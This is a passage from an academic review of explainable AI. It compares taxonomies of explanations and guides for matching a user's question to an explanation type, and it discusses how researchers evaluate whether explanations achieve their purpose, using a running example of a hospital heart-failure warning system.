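To test whether the form of an explanation matters, an experimenter has to vary the form while keeping the information the same. Nunes and Jannach found that the explanations in many studies differed in several respects at once, so nobody could tell whether length, vocabulary or format had caused the effect. They cite one experiment, by Gönül and colleagues, that tested length and confidence of wording directly and found that long and strongly confident explanations were more persuasive. This is a reason for caution, because a developer can make the wording more confident without making the system more accurate.

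More recent experiments have also changed form and content together. Ratings of understanding were higher when Truss and colleagues added text to charts, but this could have been because participants read words instead of interpreting a picture, or because the text included an interpretation that the chart did not. Siyan and colleagues' tailored assistant changed both the wording and the content of its answers.

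*Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems* (Nakatsu and Benbasat, 2003) distinguishes improvements to an explanation's content, such as adding the principles behind a recommendation, from improvements to the interface. *Effects of Interactivity and Presentation on Review-Based Explanations for Recommendations* (Hernandez Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) examines interactivity and presentation style together, using explanations of hotel recommendations based on guests' reviews. In a related dissertation, Hernandez Bocanegra built a recommender whose explanations users could explore through either a graphical interface or a conversational agent, which makes it possible to compare the two formats using the same reviews.

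Conversations are particularly hard to compare with static explanations because each user's questions determine what that user reads. A nurse who asks ten questions may understand more than one who asks two simply because of the extra information. To control for this, an experimenter could give the answers from each person's conversation to someone else as a fixed text. Any remaining difference in understanding would then come from asking the questions or from receiving answers when they were wanted.

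To measure reliance as well, the experimenter would need to include some mistaken warnings, because nurses who accept more warnings after a conversation make better decisions only if the additional warnings are correct.

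## Taxonomies that combine several properties

Every explanation has a purpose, content, an audience and a form, so several researchers have built taxonomies that record many properties. These taxonomies are hard to compare because some classify explanations, others classify the methods that generate them, and one classifies the legal and business requirements that oblige or encourage an organisation to explain its decisions. The researchers also built their taxonomies in different ways, which affected whether they included purpose.

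### Ten properties from a definition

Lacave and Díez turned each part of their definition of explaining into a group of properties. Content covers what the system presents, communication covers how it makes this understandable, and adaptation covers how it fits the explanation to the receiver's knowledge and expectations.

The definition supplied only these three headings. Lacave and Díez took some of the ten properties from Wick's earlier work and the distinction between micro and macro levels from another classification. Someone else could accept their definition and still choose different properties.

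The definition also leaves out why the receiver wants an explanation. Lacave and Díez discuss debugging a system, convincing users and teaching them as reasons to explain, but their scheme includes none of these as options, even under the property called "purpose".

The 17,496 combinations that the ten properties allow include some that are impossible and many that nobody has built.

The impossible combinations come from dependencies between properties. Lacave and Díez point out that the distinction between micro and macro levels makes no sense for an explanation of evidence, such as a diagnosis, because it doesn't analyse any reasoning. A third of the combinations focus on evidence. Ignoring the level halves the number of these, which reduces the total to 14,580.

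Other combinations are possible, but no method fits them. The methods that Lacave and Díez reviewed for explaining evidence only describe the most probable values. None helps the user understand why those values are more probable than others, though a developer could build one that did. Adaptation is also rare, since most of the reviewed methods have no model of what the user knows about either the domain or the reasoning. All methods without such models fit into 1,944 combinations, a ninth of the total, so the other eight-ninths are nearly unused and could be a starting point for researchers looking for something new to build.

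The count also assumes that each explanation fits exactly one option per property, which isn't always true. Lacave and Díez themselves say that NEOMYCIN explains at both the micro and macro levels, and they place one method for describing a network in words between description and comprehension.

Their 2004 review applied the scheme to heuristic expert systems, which imitate the reasoning of human experts. Without the property for expressing probabilities, the number of combinations falls to a third, or 5,832. The table of options still includes "evidence", but according to a footnote, explaining the evidence is the core activity of these systems and doesn't count as an explanation facility. Removing that option leaves 3,888 combinations.

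The two reviews also group their methods differently, by focus in 2002 and by ability to adapt to the user in 2004. A list of properties allows either grouping, whereas a tree would have fixed one in advance.

### A structure built from 217 papers

Nunes and Jannach instead derived their taxonomy from existing explanations. They searched four databases and found 1,209 papers, not counting duplicates. They narrowed these to 386 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 302 by checking the full texts against their inclusion criteria. They then excluded 85 more, mostly because the papers mentioned explanations without describing them in detail. One researcher assessed each paper and asked a second for an opinion in borderline cases.

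That left 217 papers, including the 190 whose explanations they labelled. Besides the 17 kinds of content, they ended up with nine labels for more general observations, such as whether an explanation was adapted to its context. They labelled presentation in a similar way.

The resulting taxonomy has eight main properties. Six describe the explanation as a whole:

- Objective covers the goals of the provider, the qualities users perceive and the purposes of the explanation itself.
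- Target is what the explanation covers: one alternative, a group of alternatives or the whole decision.
- Generality is whether the way of generating it works only in one domain or with one method of reasoning.
- Responsiveness is whether it adapts to the user's current context.
- Level of detail is whether the system can offer longer and shorter versions.
- Display is what makes it appear.

The remaining two, content and presentation, apply separately to each component of the interface. Suppose the hospital showed a sentence about the patient's breathing beside a chart of their weight over the week. The explanation would have one objective but two components, each with its own content and presentation. Lacave and Díez's scheme doesn't divide explanations into components, so someone using it would have to describe the sentence and the chart together.

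Only part of this structure came from the bottom-up method. Nunes and Jannach also drew on older taxonomies, and adapted the list of purposes and the idea of arranging objectives in levels from earlier work.

The criteria for choosing papers also affected the taxonomy. They included only explanations that help end-users with a particular decision, in systems that choose among a limited number of alternatives. The taxonomy probably has no property for the reader's role because every reader is an end-user. It accounts for differences in readers' knowledge only through responsiveness and level of detail.

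Some choices in the taxonomy rule out others. Presentation includes the baseline, which is the alternative, or group of alternatives, that the explanation compares with the recommended one. If the hospital's system recommends calling a doctor, an explanation of that recommendation can compare it with repeating the readings in an hour. If the target is the whole decision, including every alternative the system considered, no alternatives remain to serve as a baseline. Target and baseline (none, one alternative or a group) have three options each, but only seven of the nine pairs are possible. A designer should therefore choose the target before working on the presentation.

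### Fact sheets for explanation methods

A developer choosing a method for generating explanations needs to know things that users never see, such as how much computing power it requires. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, provide a template for describing a method under five headings, with 36 items in all:

- Functional (9 items): the models and data the method works with, what it can explain and how fast it runs.
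- Operational (10 items): how people use the method and what they need to know.
- Usability (11 items): qualities that matter to the reader, such as brevity.
- Safety (4 items): whether explanations reveal private data, for example, or vary when they should not.
- Validation (2 items): tests with users and tests on artificial tasks.

Sokol and Flach collected the items from research in computer science and the social sciences and grouped similar ideas that had different names. They chose the headings to suit people in different roles, so some items overlap. For instance, interaction is an operational item because whoever installs the system must know whether users can query it. It is also a usability item because readers want to steer an explanation towards what interests them.

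Purpose and audience are both operational items, under the names "function" and "explanation audience". Sokol and Flach describe several ways in which these two items affect the rest of the sheet, though they don't determine it. For example, a system for certifying a model will usually reveal more about the model than a system that explains decisions to customers, so there is a greater risk that someone will use its explanations to copy or manipulate the model.

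Other dependencies are technical. A method that works with any model cannot use the internals of a particular one, so it has to be post-hoc. It also adds a layer between the model and the reader, which can make the explanation less faithful. To adjust an explanation's complexity automatically, or to include only what is new to the reader, a system needs some estimate of what the reader already knows.

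Safety can conflict with usefulness as well. If the hospital's system relied on exact thresholds, explanation C would reveal one by giving the oxygen reading at which the warning disappears. The system could say "slightly higher" instead, as Sokol and Flach suggest for such cases, but then the nurse would not know how close the patient was to the threshold.

As an example, Sokol and Flach completed a sheet for LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a much simpler model. Other researchers had already found that LIME's explanations could be unstable. Sokol and Flach argue that a template like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems. This is plausible, since the template includes an item on stability, but they wrote it after the problems were known.

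The template mixes properties that describe an explanation with qualities that someone has to measure, so a completed sheet contains both classifications and test results. A developer can see whether a method produces text or charts, but needs an experiment to find out whether readers understand them.

### A survey of surveys and its offshoot

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also sort methods, but they built their taxonomy from other people's surveys. They searched for work published from 2010 to early 2021, reviewed over 70 surveys, identified terms that meant the same thing, and arranged what remained to follow the steps of building an explanation system.

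Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy has three parts. The first is the problem definition, which covers the task and how far people can understand the model without help. The second is the explanator, the component that produces explanations, with its inputs, outputs, interactivity and any formal constraints. The third is the set of metrics for evaluating the result. Schwalbe and Finzel classified more than 50 methods to show that the categories work in practice.

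The order is useful because earlier choices limit later ones. Some methods that highlight the influential parts of an image need the model's continuous scores, while one family of methods that approximates a model with logical rules needs yes-or-no outputs. If the hospital's system released only "warning" or "no warning", without the 60 per cent risk, those highlighting methods would not work, but the rule-based methods might.

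This sequence does not include the explanation's purpose. Schwalbe and Finzel agree that a designer should begin by working out that purpose and the requirements that follow from it, but they deliberately leave this analysis, including the background of the explanation's reader, to other work. They refer readers to several surveys they reviewed that concern the people who need explanations. Their taxonomy can therefore help a designer find a method that meets a set of requirements, but the designer has to supply those requirements.

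*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* restores both missing properties. It adapts Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme to explanations that a language model writes when prompted. A researcher in explainable AI, several model developers, a technical manager and an organisational decision-maker reviewed the original scheme together until they agreed on what to keep. The paper mentions no end-users in the group.

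The result has 13 subcategories under three headings: context, generation and presentation, and evaluation. Context now includes the audience and the explanation's goal, which can be to help people understand the model, inform them about the task or help them detect errors. The group removed two properties, whether an explanation is model-agnostic and whether it is local, because every explanation in scope is both.

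The paper's example is a system that looks for unusual events in drone images, such as a bus travelling on a bike path. The operator needs to know why the event is abnormal, so the explanation contrasts what the system expected with what it observed and gives a level of confidence. A developer needs to know why the model flagged the event, and might get the image with the relevant regions highlighted. Field agents want to know what is happening and how to respond. An auditor wants to know whether the decision followed the rules.

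Audience and goal change together in this example, so it cannot show whether a designer needs to consider both. Comparing a trainee and an experienced operator with the same goal would have been a better test.

Two of the subcategories also overlap in conversation. "Input" covers what the language model receives, and "interactivity" covers how users refine an explanation. A nurse who types "why does her weight matter?" is both giving the model input and refining the explanation.

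### Nine dimensions for legal requirements

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation that makes such decisions must inform the people concerned and let them contest the outcome. To turn rules like these into explanations, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022), in *A taxonomy of explanations to support Explainability-by-Design*, sort the requirements that explanations must meet.

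The researchers began with two cases, credit scoring for loans and the partly automated allocation of school places in the UK. They identified the explanations the rules called for, grouped their common features into dimensions and compared the result with the research literature. They repeated the process until a round didn't add, merge or split anything.

Of the nine dimensions, source records where a requirement comes from, and priority records whether it is compulsory. Two more record the intended recipient and the goal. Content covers the minimum information and its sensitivity and confidentiality, and scope records whether the explanation applies to one case or can be reused. The last three concern delivery: whether the explanation comes before or after the event (perspective), whether the recipient has to ask for it (autonomy), and what prompts it (trigger).

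Tsakalakis and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented applicant, Alex, who asks a bank for a loan. The bank refuses, tells Alex that the cause was a negative credit history, lists three late payments and says how to request a review. The bank's staff see a different explanation, which gives Alex's score of 715 and the threshold of 750. Both explanations concern the same decision, but their requirements differ in recipient, goal and confidentiality.

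Software can use the classification to assemble such explanations. The minimum content determines which records the software retrieves from the decision's log, the recipient and goal guide the wording, and the other dimensions determine when the explanation appears and who sees it.

The taxonomy describes purpose in unusual detail, with 11 goals concerned with understanding and 12 with taking action, such as correcting data or making a complaint. Even so, different requirements often have the same goals. Tsakalakis and colleagues derived 19 requirements from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, and from related guidance. Seven of them have the same recipient and the same three goals (information, transparency and fairness), although one of the seven calls for the types of data used and another for the likely effect on the applicant. A designer would have to read the minimum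 content of each requirement to tell them apart.

The dimensions are not fully independent either. A requirement that the law states explicitly is always compulsory, so its source determines its priority. An explanation that the recipient must request typically has the recipient's action as its trigger. These overlaps matter little in a compliance checklist, where the priority column saves someone from looking up the law, but they would inflate any count of possible combinations.

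### The taxonomies side by side

The table shows where each taxonomy records the four main properties. Some entries fit only approximately, because the builders divided the subject differently.

| Taxonomy and what it sorts | Purpose | Content | Audience | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacave and Díez: explanation methods, 10 properties | Absent, despite a property with that name | Focus, level, causality, description or comprehension | Knowledge of the domain and of the reasoning | Interaction, display, expression of probability, level of detail |
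| Nunes and Jannach: explanations in advice-giving systems, 8 properties | Three levels of objective | Inputs, knowledge base, reasoning process, output | Only through responsiveness and level of detail | Format, baseline, trigger |
| Sokol and Flach: explanation methods, 36 items | Function | Target, breadth, kind of explanation | Type and level of background knowledge | Medium, interaction |
| Schwalbe and Finzel: explanation methods, 3 stages | Left to prior analysis | Output of the explanator | Left to prior analysis | Output and interactivity |
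| The 2025 taxonomy: prompted explanations in natural language, 13 subcategories | Three goals | Output type, such as examples or counterfactuals | Five roles | Presentation form, interactivity |
| Tsakalakis and colleagues: requirements for explanations, 9 dimensions | 23 goals | Minimum content, sensitivity, confidentiality | Recipients inside and outside the organisation | Perspective, autonomy, trigger |

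Every taxonomy in the table covers content and form, but they cover purpose and audience less consistently. The two that omit purpose or leave it to earlier analysis both classify methods. This is understandable because one method can serve many purposes, but Sokol and Flach show that a taxonomy of methods can at least record the uses a method's developers intended.

Anyone combining these taxonomies also has to watch for words that change meaning:

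- "Display" is the choice between text, graphics and multimedia for Lacave and Díez. For Nunes and Jannach, it is whether an explanation appears automatically, on request or according to context.
- "Perspective" means before or after the event in the legal taxonomy. Nunes and Jannach use it to separate explanations of why an alternative is suitable from explanations of why its drawbacks are acceptable.
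- "Scope" is how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, according to Sokol and Flach. For Tsakalakis and colleagues, it is whether the same explanation works in other cases. Contact details for appeals have universal scope in their sense, although they describe no part of a model.
- "Transparency" is a purpose of explanations for Nunes and Jannach, but Schwalbe and Finzel use it for a model whose workings a person can understand.
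- "Completeness" is how well an explanation generalises beyond its original case in the fact sheets. In the 2025 taxonomy, it means covering every relevant factor behind an output. An explanation that listed all six of the hospital's measurements for one patient might be complete in the second sense and tell the nurse little about anyone else.

A designer who matches properties by name could therefore end up comparing a choice of medium with a choice of trigger. Comparing the properties' options is safer.

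### Sorting by structure instead of use

In *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) instead start by dividing an explanation into the explanandum (the thing to be explained), the information that explains it, and the relationship between the two. Their main typology sorts explanations by explanandum. They also mention possible typologies that would sort them by how the explaining information is presented or how it relates to the explanandum.

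In the hospital example, explanations A and C would share an explanandum, because both explain why the system issued a warning. They would differ in their relationship to it, since A lists what contributed to the warning and C gives a change that would have prevented it. Explanation B has a different explanandum, the link between the measurements and heart failure. Explanation D is harder to place, because its record of past warnings helps a nurse decide whether to believe the warning but doesn't explain why the system issued it.

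Yao instead classifies explanations by what they could help someone change. Suppose a nurse wants to understand a warning and an engineer wants to trace it to a faulty part of the model. Their explanations have the same explanandum, the warning, so a typology based on the explanandum alone would group them together. Yao would separate them because the engineer needs a diagnosis of the mechanism, while the nurse needs an account that makes the output understandable.

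An explanation classified by its structure stays in the same category when someone finds a new use for it. However, what needs explaining about a warning depends on the comparison the user has in mind. A user may want to know why the system issued a warning for this patient and not the one in the next bed, or why it issued one today and not yesterday. If the typology includes the comparison in the explanandum (the thing to be explained), then the explanandum already contains part of the user's need. If it omits the comparison, it cannot distinguish the answers to these two questions.

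A taxonomy can classify explanations both by what they explain and by their purpose, so the main disagreement is over which property comes first. Lacave and Díez's "focus" and Sokol and Flach's "target" already record what an explanation explains. One aim of Cabitza and colleagues is to support clear inventories of explanations, and it makes sense to organize an inventory first by what is explained. Someone designing for a particular nurse would do better to start with what the nurse has to decide.

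## From a user's question to a type of explanation

A nurse is more likely to ask "why has it gone off again?" than to ask for a justification, so the designer must work out which type of explanation would answer the question. Researchers have published several guides to this step, and one group has built software that attempts it automatically.

### Ten questions and the goals behind them

Mueller and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, which they call triggers. They match each one to what the person needs to understand and what the person wants to accomplish:

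| Trigger | Needs to understand | Wants to accomplish |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Use | The main task |
| How does it work? | Mechanism | A feeling of satisfaction |
| What did it just do? | Mechanism | A feeling of sufficiency |
| What is it for? | Its function | Usefulness |
| What is it about to do? | Observability | Trust and reliance |
| How much work will this be? | Usability | The main task |
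| What should I do when it makes a mistake? | Anticipation | Control |
| How can I keep it from failing? | Surprise | Adaptation, a way round the problem |
| What would a different x have led it to do? | Mechanism | Curiosity, trust and reliance |
| Why didn't it do z? | Anticipation, surprise | Curiosity, trust and reliance |

Suppose a nurse asks what to do when a warning is wrong. According to the table, the nurse wants control, so they need to know what usually causes false warnings and how to override one, not just how the system calculates its score.

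The table is less useful to a designer who starts from the goal. The last two questions have the same goals, but one is about a hypothetical case and the other is about something that failed to happen. A designer who knows only that nurses should rely on the system appropriately could not tell which question to answer. The table also doesn't show which type of explanation suits each question.

The plain question "why did it do that?" is missing, although MYCIN had a command for it. Mueller and colleagues stress that good explanations are contrastive, so they may regard this question as a form of "why didn't it do z?" in which the user doesn't state z.

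A complete explanation would answer all ten questions, but a user may want only one or two answers. Which ones they want depends partly on when they ask. Mueller and colleagues found that people tend to want to know how a system works while they are learning it and, once they are using it, why it treated a particular case as it did. The hospital could therefore explain the mechanism in training and leave it off the warning screen.

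### Nine types and their conditions

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) links users' questions to named types of explanation. It takes nine types from the research literature and gives each one sufficiency conditions, which state what an explanation must be based on to belong to that type. The questions below are adapted to the hospital.

| Type | Question it answers | What must be available |
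|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Which earlier patients got this warning? | A similar earlier case that had an explanation |
| Contextual | What else about the situation prompted it? | Relevant information beyond the explicit inputs |
| Contrastive | Why call a doctor instead of repeating the readings? | Two recommendations to compare, and the facts that lead to each |
| Counterfactual | What if the oxygen reading were 95 per cent? | Different inputs and the recommendation they would produce |
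| Everyday | Why does the warning make sense? | An account of the world that fits what the user already knows |
| Scientific | Which studies support it? | Results of rigorous research |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if we followed the advice? | A working imitation of the situation |
| Statistical | How often do such patients recover? | Figures on how often the outcome occurs |
| Trace-based | What steps led to the warning? | A record of the system's steps |

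These conditions let a designer rule out some types before writing any text. For example, a system that keeps no record of its steps can't provide a trace-based explanation.

The ontology states the conditions in a formal language so that software can apply them. To count as contextual, an explanation must be based on at least one of the system's recommendations and at least one piece of contextual knowledge about the situation or the record of the person or thing the system is assessing. Suppose the hospital's system warns about a patient and adds that the patient received two litres of fluid through a drip during yesterday's operation. This explanation qualifies because the warning is a recommendation and the fact about the fluid is contextual knowledge about the patient.

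However, the software can reach this result only after someone has labelled the fluid as contextual knowledge. The written definition limits contextual explanations to information other than the explicit inputs, but the formal condition doesn't check this. If the system had used the fluid to calculate its score and someone had mislabelled it as contextual knowledge, the software would wrongly classify the explanation as contextual. A person therefore has to judge what kind of knowledge each fact is.

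An explanation can also belong to more than one type. In an example from Chari and colleagues, a clinician asks why a patient should have drug B and not drug A. The system finds that drug A is insufficient because the patient has high blood sugar, and that guidelines recommend drug B over drug A. The explanation is contrastive because it compares the two recommendations. If the guideline is based on a study, the explanation is also scientific, because a scientific explanation may be based on a recommendation that used scientific knowledge.

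Chari and colleagues also investigated which types clinicians needed. They consulted three diabetes specialists, built a prototype, and watched clinicians use it to work through a complex case. More than half of the explanations the clinicians needed were everyday or contextual. The everyday ones mostly drew on clinicians' own experience of similar patients. Traces were suited to planning a treatment, scientific explanations to criticising a plan, and contrastive ones to choosing between possible diagnoses. This evidence comes from very few specialists in one area of medicine, but it suggests that a designer should consider the task as well as the wording of the question.

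### From a question to a finished text

The ontology later grew to fifteen types, and *MetaExplainer* uses it to answer questions automatically. The system handles five: case-based, contrastive, counterfactual, data (what data the model used, and how) and rationale (the reasons for a decision). These five don't include the two types that the diabetes clinicians needed most.

The researchers tested the system on a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. It answers a question in four steps:

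1. A language model turns the question into a logical statement and picks a type. If a user asks why diabetes is more likely in a woman aged 60 whose body mass index (BMI) is 28, it should extract the age and the BMI and pick "contrastive".
2. The system looks up the type in the ontology to find a suitable method. Contrastive explanations use SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. Rationale explanations use RuleXAI, which produces if-then rules.
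3. It runs the method on the diabetes model and stores the results in a table.
4. A language model retrieves the relevant results and writes them up, following a template for the type.

In one example, the question concerned a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18. The system picked "rationale" as the explanation type and produced two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and a BMI above 37.05 means diabetes. The paper presents these rules as responsible for predicting diabetes in this man, but under the first rule he would not have it. The text described the rules as "a clear guideline". It also reported that nobody in the data, which covered only women, matched him, and then gave averages for other patients.

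The evaluation found problems at several steps. The language model picked the right type of explanation for only 27 of 53 test questions. It was right on 11 of 12 rationale questions and all 3 counterfactual ones, but on 1 of 14 case-based questions and none of the 5 contrastive ones. Its logical statements scored 59 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers.

The SHAP scores had a faithfulness of 0.71, which the paper's abstract gives as 70 per cent, but the rules had a fidelity to the diabetes model of only 0.31.

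For the finished texts, faithfulness instead means how well the results being summarised support the text's statements. The score was 25 per cent across 170 explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the texts were close to the methods' output. A user could therefore receive a suitable type of explanation, based on a reasonable method, and still read claims that the method's results don't support.

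The experiments ran from April to June 2024, and current language models would probably be better at sorting questions and summarising tables. But better models would not settle which type of explanation a question calls for. The questions about the woman and the man both concern one person's risk of diabetes, but the paper treats the first as contrastive and the second as a request for a rationale. Gilbert's objection that questions are ambiguous applies here too, so it might help if the model asked users what they want to compare.

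The link between contrastive explanations and SHAP is also questionable. The ontology defines a contrastive explanation as one that compares the output with an alternative and gives the facts that would have led to each. SHAP's list of influential inputs doesn't include an alternative, so whoever writes the explanation has to add one.

### What the learning technique allows

A suitable type is of no use if the system can't produce it. Three distinctions help a designer match an application to a learning technique:

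- **Source:** an explanation can come from the reasoning that produced the output, or a separate method can construct it afterwards.
- **Depth:** it can describe how the model used the inputs, or go further and describe how training produced the model.
- **Scope:** it can justify a single output, or teach the user something that applies to other cases.

The three distinctions have two options each, which gives eight combinations. A nurse who wants to check one warning may be content with an explanation constructed afterwards that covers only the inputs. An engineer who wants to know why the model learnt to ignore low oxygen needs an account of its actual reasoning and its training. A medical student needs an explanation that teaches patterns that hold in patients as well as in the model.

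Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, can in principle supply all eight combinations. The path through the tree gives the reasoning, and developers can keep training records showing which patients each test was based on. A deep neural network is harder to explain through its internal workings, so developers often rely on explanations constructed afterwards. These may use some of the network's internal values, in which case they are partly based on its reasoning.

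But a tree's rules are not always informative. Suppose patients are at risk if they weigh more today than yesterday. An ordinary decision tree compares one measurement at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate this pattern with many smaller rules, such as "today's weight is above 80 kilograms and yesterday's was below 80", then the same at 81, 82 and so on. The predictions could be accurate and the trace faithful, yet a student who read every rule might never notice the pattern. A designer who needs to teach it should give the model the change in weight as an input.

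### Which qualities matter for which use

Several methods may produce the same type of explanation, so the designer also has to choose between them. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers about which qualities matter most. Participants rated the importance of 12 qualities for different uses on a five-point scale. The experts considered up to six uses, but the crowd workers considered five because most of them had no experience of improving models.

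The qualities included stability (similar cases get similar explanations), translucence (the explanation is open about its own limits) and uncertainty (it conveys how confident the AI is). The highest average ratings from the two groups combined were:

| Use | Highest-rated qualities |
|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, uncertainty 4.24 |
| Assessing what a system can do | Comprehensibility, uncertainty and translucence, all 4.24 |
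| Making a decision | Uncertainty 4.31, translucence 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 |
| Adjusting a system's behaviour | Translucence 4.46, uncertainty 4.34, faithfulness 4.31 |
| Learning about the domain | Stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, comprehensibility 4.19 |
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness 4.66, translucence 4.36, completeness 4.28 |

Faithfulness ranked first overall, but it mattered more for an audit than for a first look at a system. People put less weight on comprehensibility when adjusting a system than when making a decision. One expert explained that someone changing the settings has time to think.

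The two groups disagreed about whether the user or the system should tailor an explanation to the user. For decisions, experts rated interactivity 4.29 and crowd workers rated it 3.81. For adjusting a system, experts rated personalisation only 2.94, while crowd workers rated it 4.09. Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagined users searching for answers, whereas users wanted the system to offer suitable ones. That is plausible, though the groups may also have understood "interactivity" and "personalisation" differently.

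The survey records opinions, and many of the differences between qualities are too small to guide a choice. Each expert considered one of five applications, which included medical diagnosis. The results did not differ significantly between applications, but with only about seven experts for each, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The crowd workers considered only a system for personal investment.

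Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. A designer would multiply a method's score on each quality by that quality's importance, then add the results. An invented example reveals a weakness in this approach. Suppose an auditor is choosing between two methods and considers only faithfulness (4.66 for auditing) and comprehensibility (3.60). Method X scores 5 and 2 out of 5, while method Y scores 3 and 5:

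- X: (5 × 4.66) + (2 × 3.60) = 30.50
- Y: (3 × 4.66) + (5 × 3.60) = 31.98

The less faithful method scores higher, although faithfulness was clearly the top priority for audits. The weights are so similar that a method can make up for misdescribing the model by being very clear. An auditor would do better to set a minimum level of faithfulness and compare only the methods that reach it.

### Users who take another route

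All these guides assume that a designer can predict which explanation someone will use to reach a goal. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) offers another such guide but also reports evidence against this assumption.

The guide by Lim and colleagues covers three goals. To find the cause of an output, users can look for odd values among the inputs, or read why the system produced that output or why it did not produce another. To learn how the system behaves in general, they can look at its level of certainty or at example cases. To predict and control it, they can read its rules, find out what would change the output, or try hypothetical inputs. For this last goal, Lim and colleagues know of no suitable explanation based only on the influence of each input.

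Later studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey provide the contrary evidence. They studied applications that respond to a user's surroundings, and found that people reasoned in ways the researchers had not expected and preferred different types of explanation even for the same task. For example, to learn how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some people could use its "what if" explanation, while others could learn the same thing by actually putting the app in that situation and reading its explanation of why it responded as it did.

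A mapping from goals to explanation types therefore works better as a list of sensible defaults than as a rule. A designer also can't conclude that nobody wants to predict what the system will do just because nobody uses the "what if" feature.

How freely users can substitute one type of explanation for another depends on the setting. Users can easily experiment with a phone app, but a nurse can't lower a patient's oxygen to see whether a warning appears, so a hypothetical explanation may be the only safe option. A developer with a copy of the system and some old records can either experiment or use a hypothetical explanation.

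### The four hospital explanations, for a doctor and a developer

We can now classify the hospital's four explanations on all four properties. The first reader is the ward cardiologist, who must decide whether to examine a patient immediately. The audience is a professional user who knows a lot about heart failure but little about how the system reasons.

| Explanation | Purpose | Content | Form |
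|---|---|---|---|
| A: three measurements | Check whether the warning fits the patient | The inputs that most raised the score | A short ranked list, shown with every warning |
| B: medical reasons | Refresh or check medical knowledge | A justification from the domain | Text behind a link |
| C: oxygen reading that would cancel the warning | See how close the patient is to the threshold | A counterfactual | One sentence, on request |
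| D: past warnings | Decide how far to rely on the warning | The system's past performance | "60 of the last 100", shown with every warning |

The second reader is the developer who maintains the software and wants to reduce false alarms. This developer knows how the system reasons but knows little about heart failure.

| Explanation | Purpose | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find a faulty sensor or an input with too much influence | The influence of all six inputs, over many cases | A table the engineer can sort and search |
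| B | Judge whether those influences make medical sense | The same justification, with medical terms defined | Text beside the table |
| C | Find places where a tiny change reverses the output | Counterfactuals for any input | A tool for changing inputs and running the model again |
| D | Detect a fall in accuracy | Past performance by week and ward, including missed cases | A chart, with an automatic alert |

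The value of explanation B varies the most between users. The cardiologist already knows what it says, but the engineer may need it to understand why rapid weight gain should count for so much. A designer who matched explanations to roles might have shown the medical reasons only to medical staff.

Explanation A gives the engineer a place to start looking for the fault but does not diagnose it. Gilpin and colleagues describe how a map of the influential parts of a cancer scan may highlight the name of the hospital. The map describes the model correctly and shows that the model has learnt something it should not have. If a cardiologist saw an equally irrelevant item in A, they could dismiss that one warning, but the engineer would have to check whether the same fault affected other patients.

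Explanation D needs the largest addition. The record of 60 correct warnings out of 100 covers only patients who triggered a warning, so it leaves out anyone who developed heart failure without one. The cardiologist doesn't need the number of such patients to judge a warning that has already appeared. But an engineer trying to reduce false alarms without that number could raise the threshold, see the record improve to 80 out of 100, and not notice that the system was missing more patients.

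## Whether explanations achieve their intended purpose

When a designer records that explanation A helps a cardiologist check a warning, the designer is only stating an intention. The cardiologist might instead glance at the three measurements, feel reassured that the system has reasons, and accept a warning that a closer look would have ruled out. Someone has to watch people use the explanation to find out which happens, because reading it is not enough.

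### Intended purpose and measured effect

Mueller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this difficulty. They argue that material offered as an explanation "is only an explanation if it results in good effect" for particular people. In their view, whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on how it interacts with the learner's knowledge and beliefs, the demands of the situation, and the learner's goals. A plain description that nobody meant as an explanation could therefore become one by clearing up somebody's confusion.

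If this is right, a designer can't classify an explanation until someone has used it. An explanation also could never fail, because a failed one would not be an explanation. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by calling the material a "candidate explanation", which is close to the broad definition of an explanation as material a system offers to help someone.

An explanation's effect depends on who uses it and for what task, as well as on its content, so a taxonomy can record purpose and effect separately. The designer can state the purpose before anyone has read the explanation. The effect has to come from a study, and the record should include who took part, what they were doing and what the researchers compared the explanation with. For example, an explanation's purpose might be to help nurses judge warnings. A study might find that 40 nurses on two wards who saw the explanation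 dismissed more false warnings than nurses who saw only the score. If a trial at another hospital found no difference, the taxonomy would list that result as a second effect under the same purpose.

Researchers divide their measures in a similar way. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reports that some measures assess the explanation itself, such as its completeness, and others assess its effects on users, such as their trust or performance. A good result on the first kind doesn't guarantee a good result on the second. For example, Explanation A could list exactly the right measurements without ever changing a nurse's decision.

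### How often researchers check

Nunes and Jannach looked for the intended purposes of explanations in 190 studies. Most of these studies could not have shown whether the explanations achieved their purposes, because only 40 (21 per cent) included any evaluation beyond a toy example. None of the studies from the 1980s did, and only 20 of the 56 from 2010 to 2016 did. About half of the evaluations were user studies. Others measured things like computing speed or the share of a user's preferences that an explanation mentioned. So at most about one study in nine could have tested on users whether the explanation did what its designers wanted.

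The user studies often measured something other than the explanations' stated purpose. The most common method was a questionnaire about people's opinions. These questionnaires frequently covered satisfaction, although few researchers named it as their aim. Mueller and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their review. Researchers agree that users' understanding of a system is crucial, but few of the studies tested it directly.

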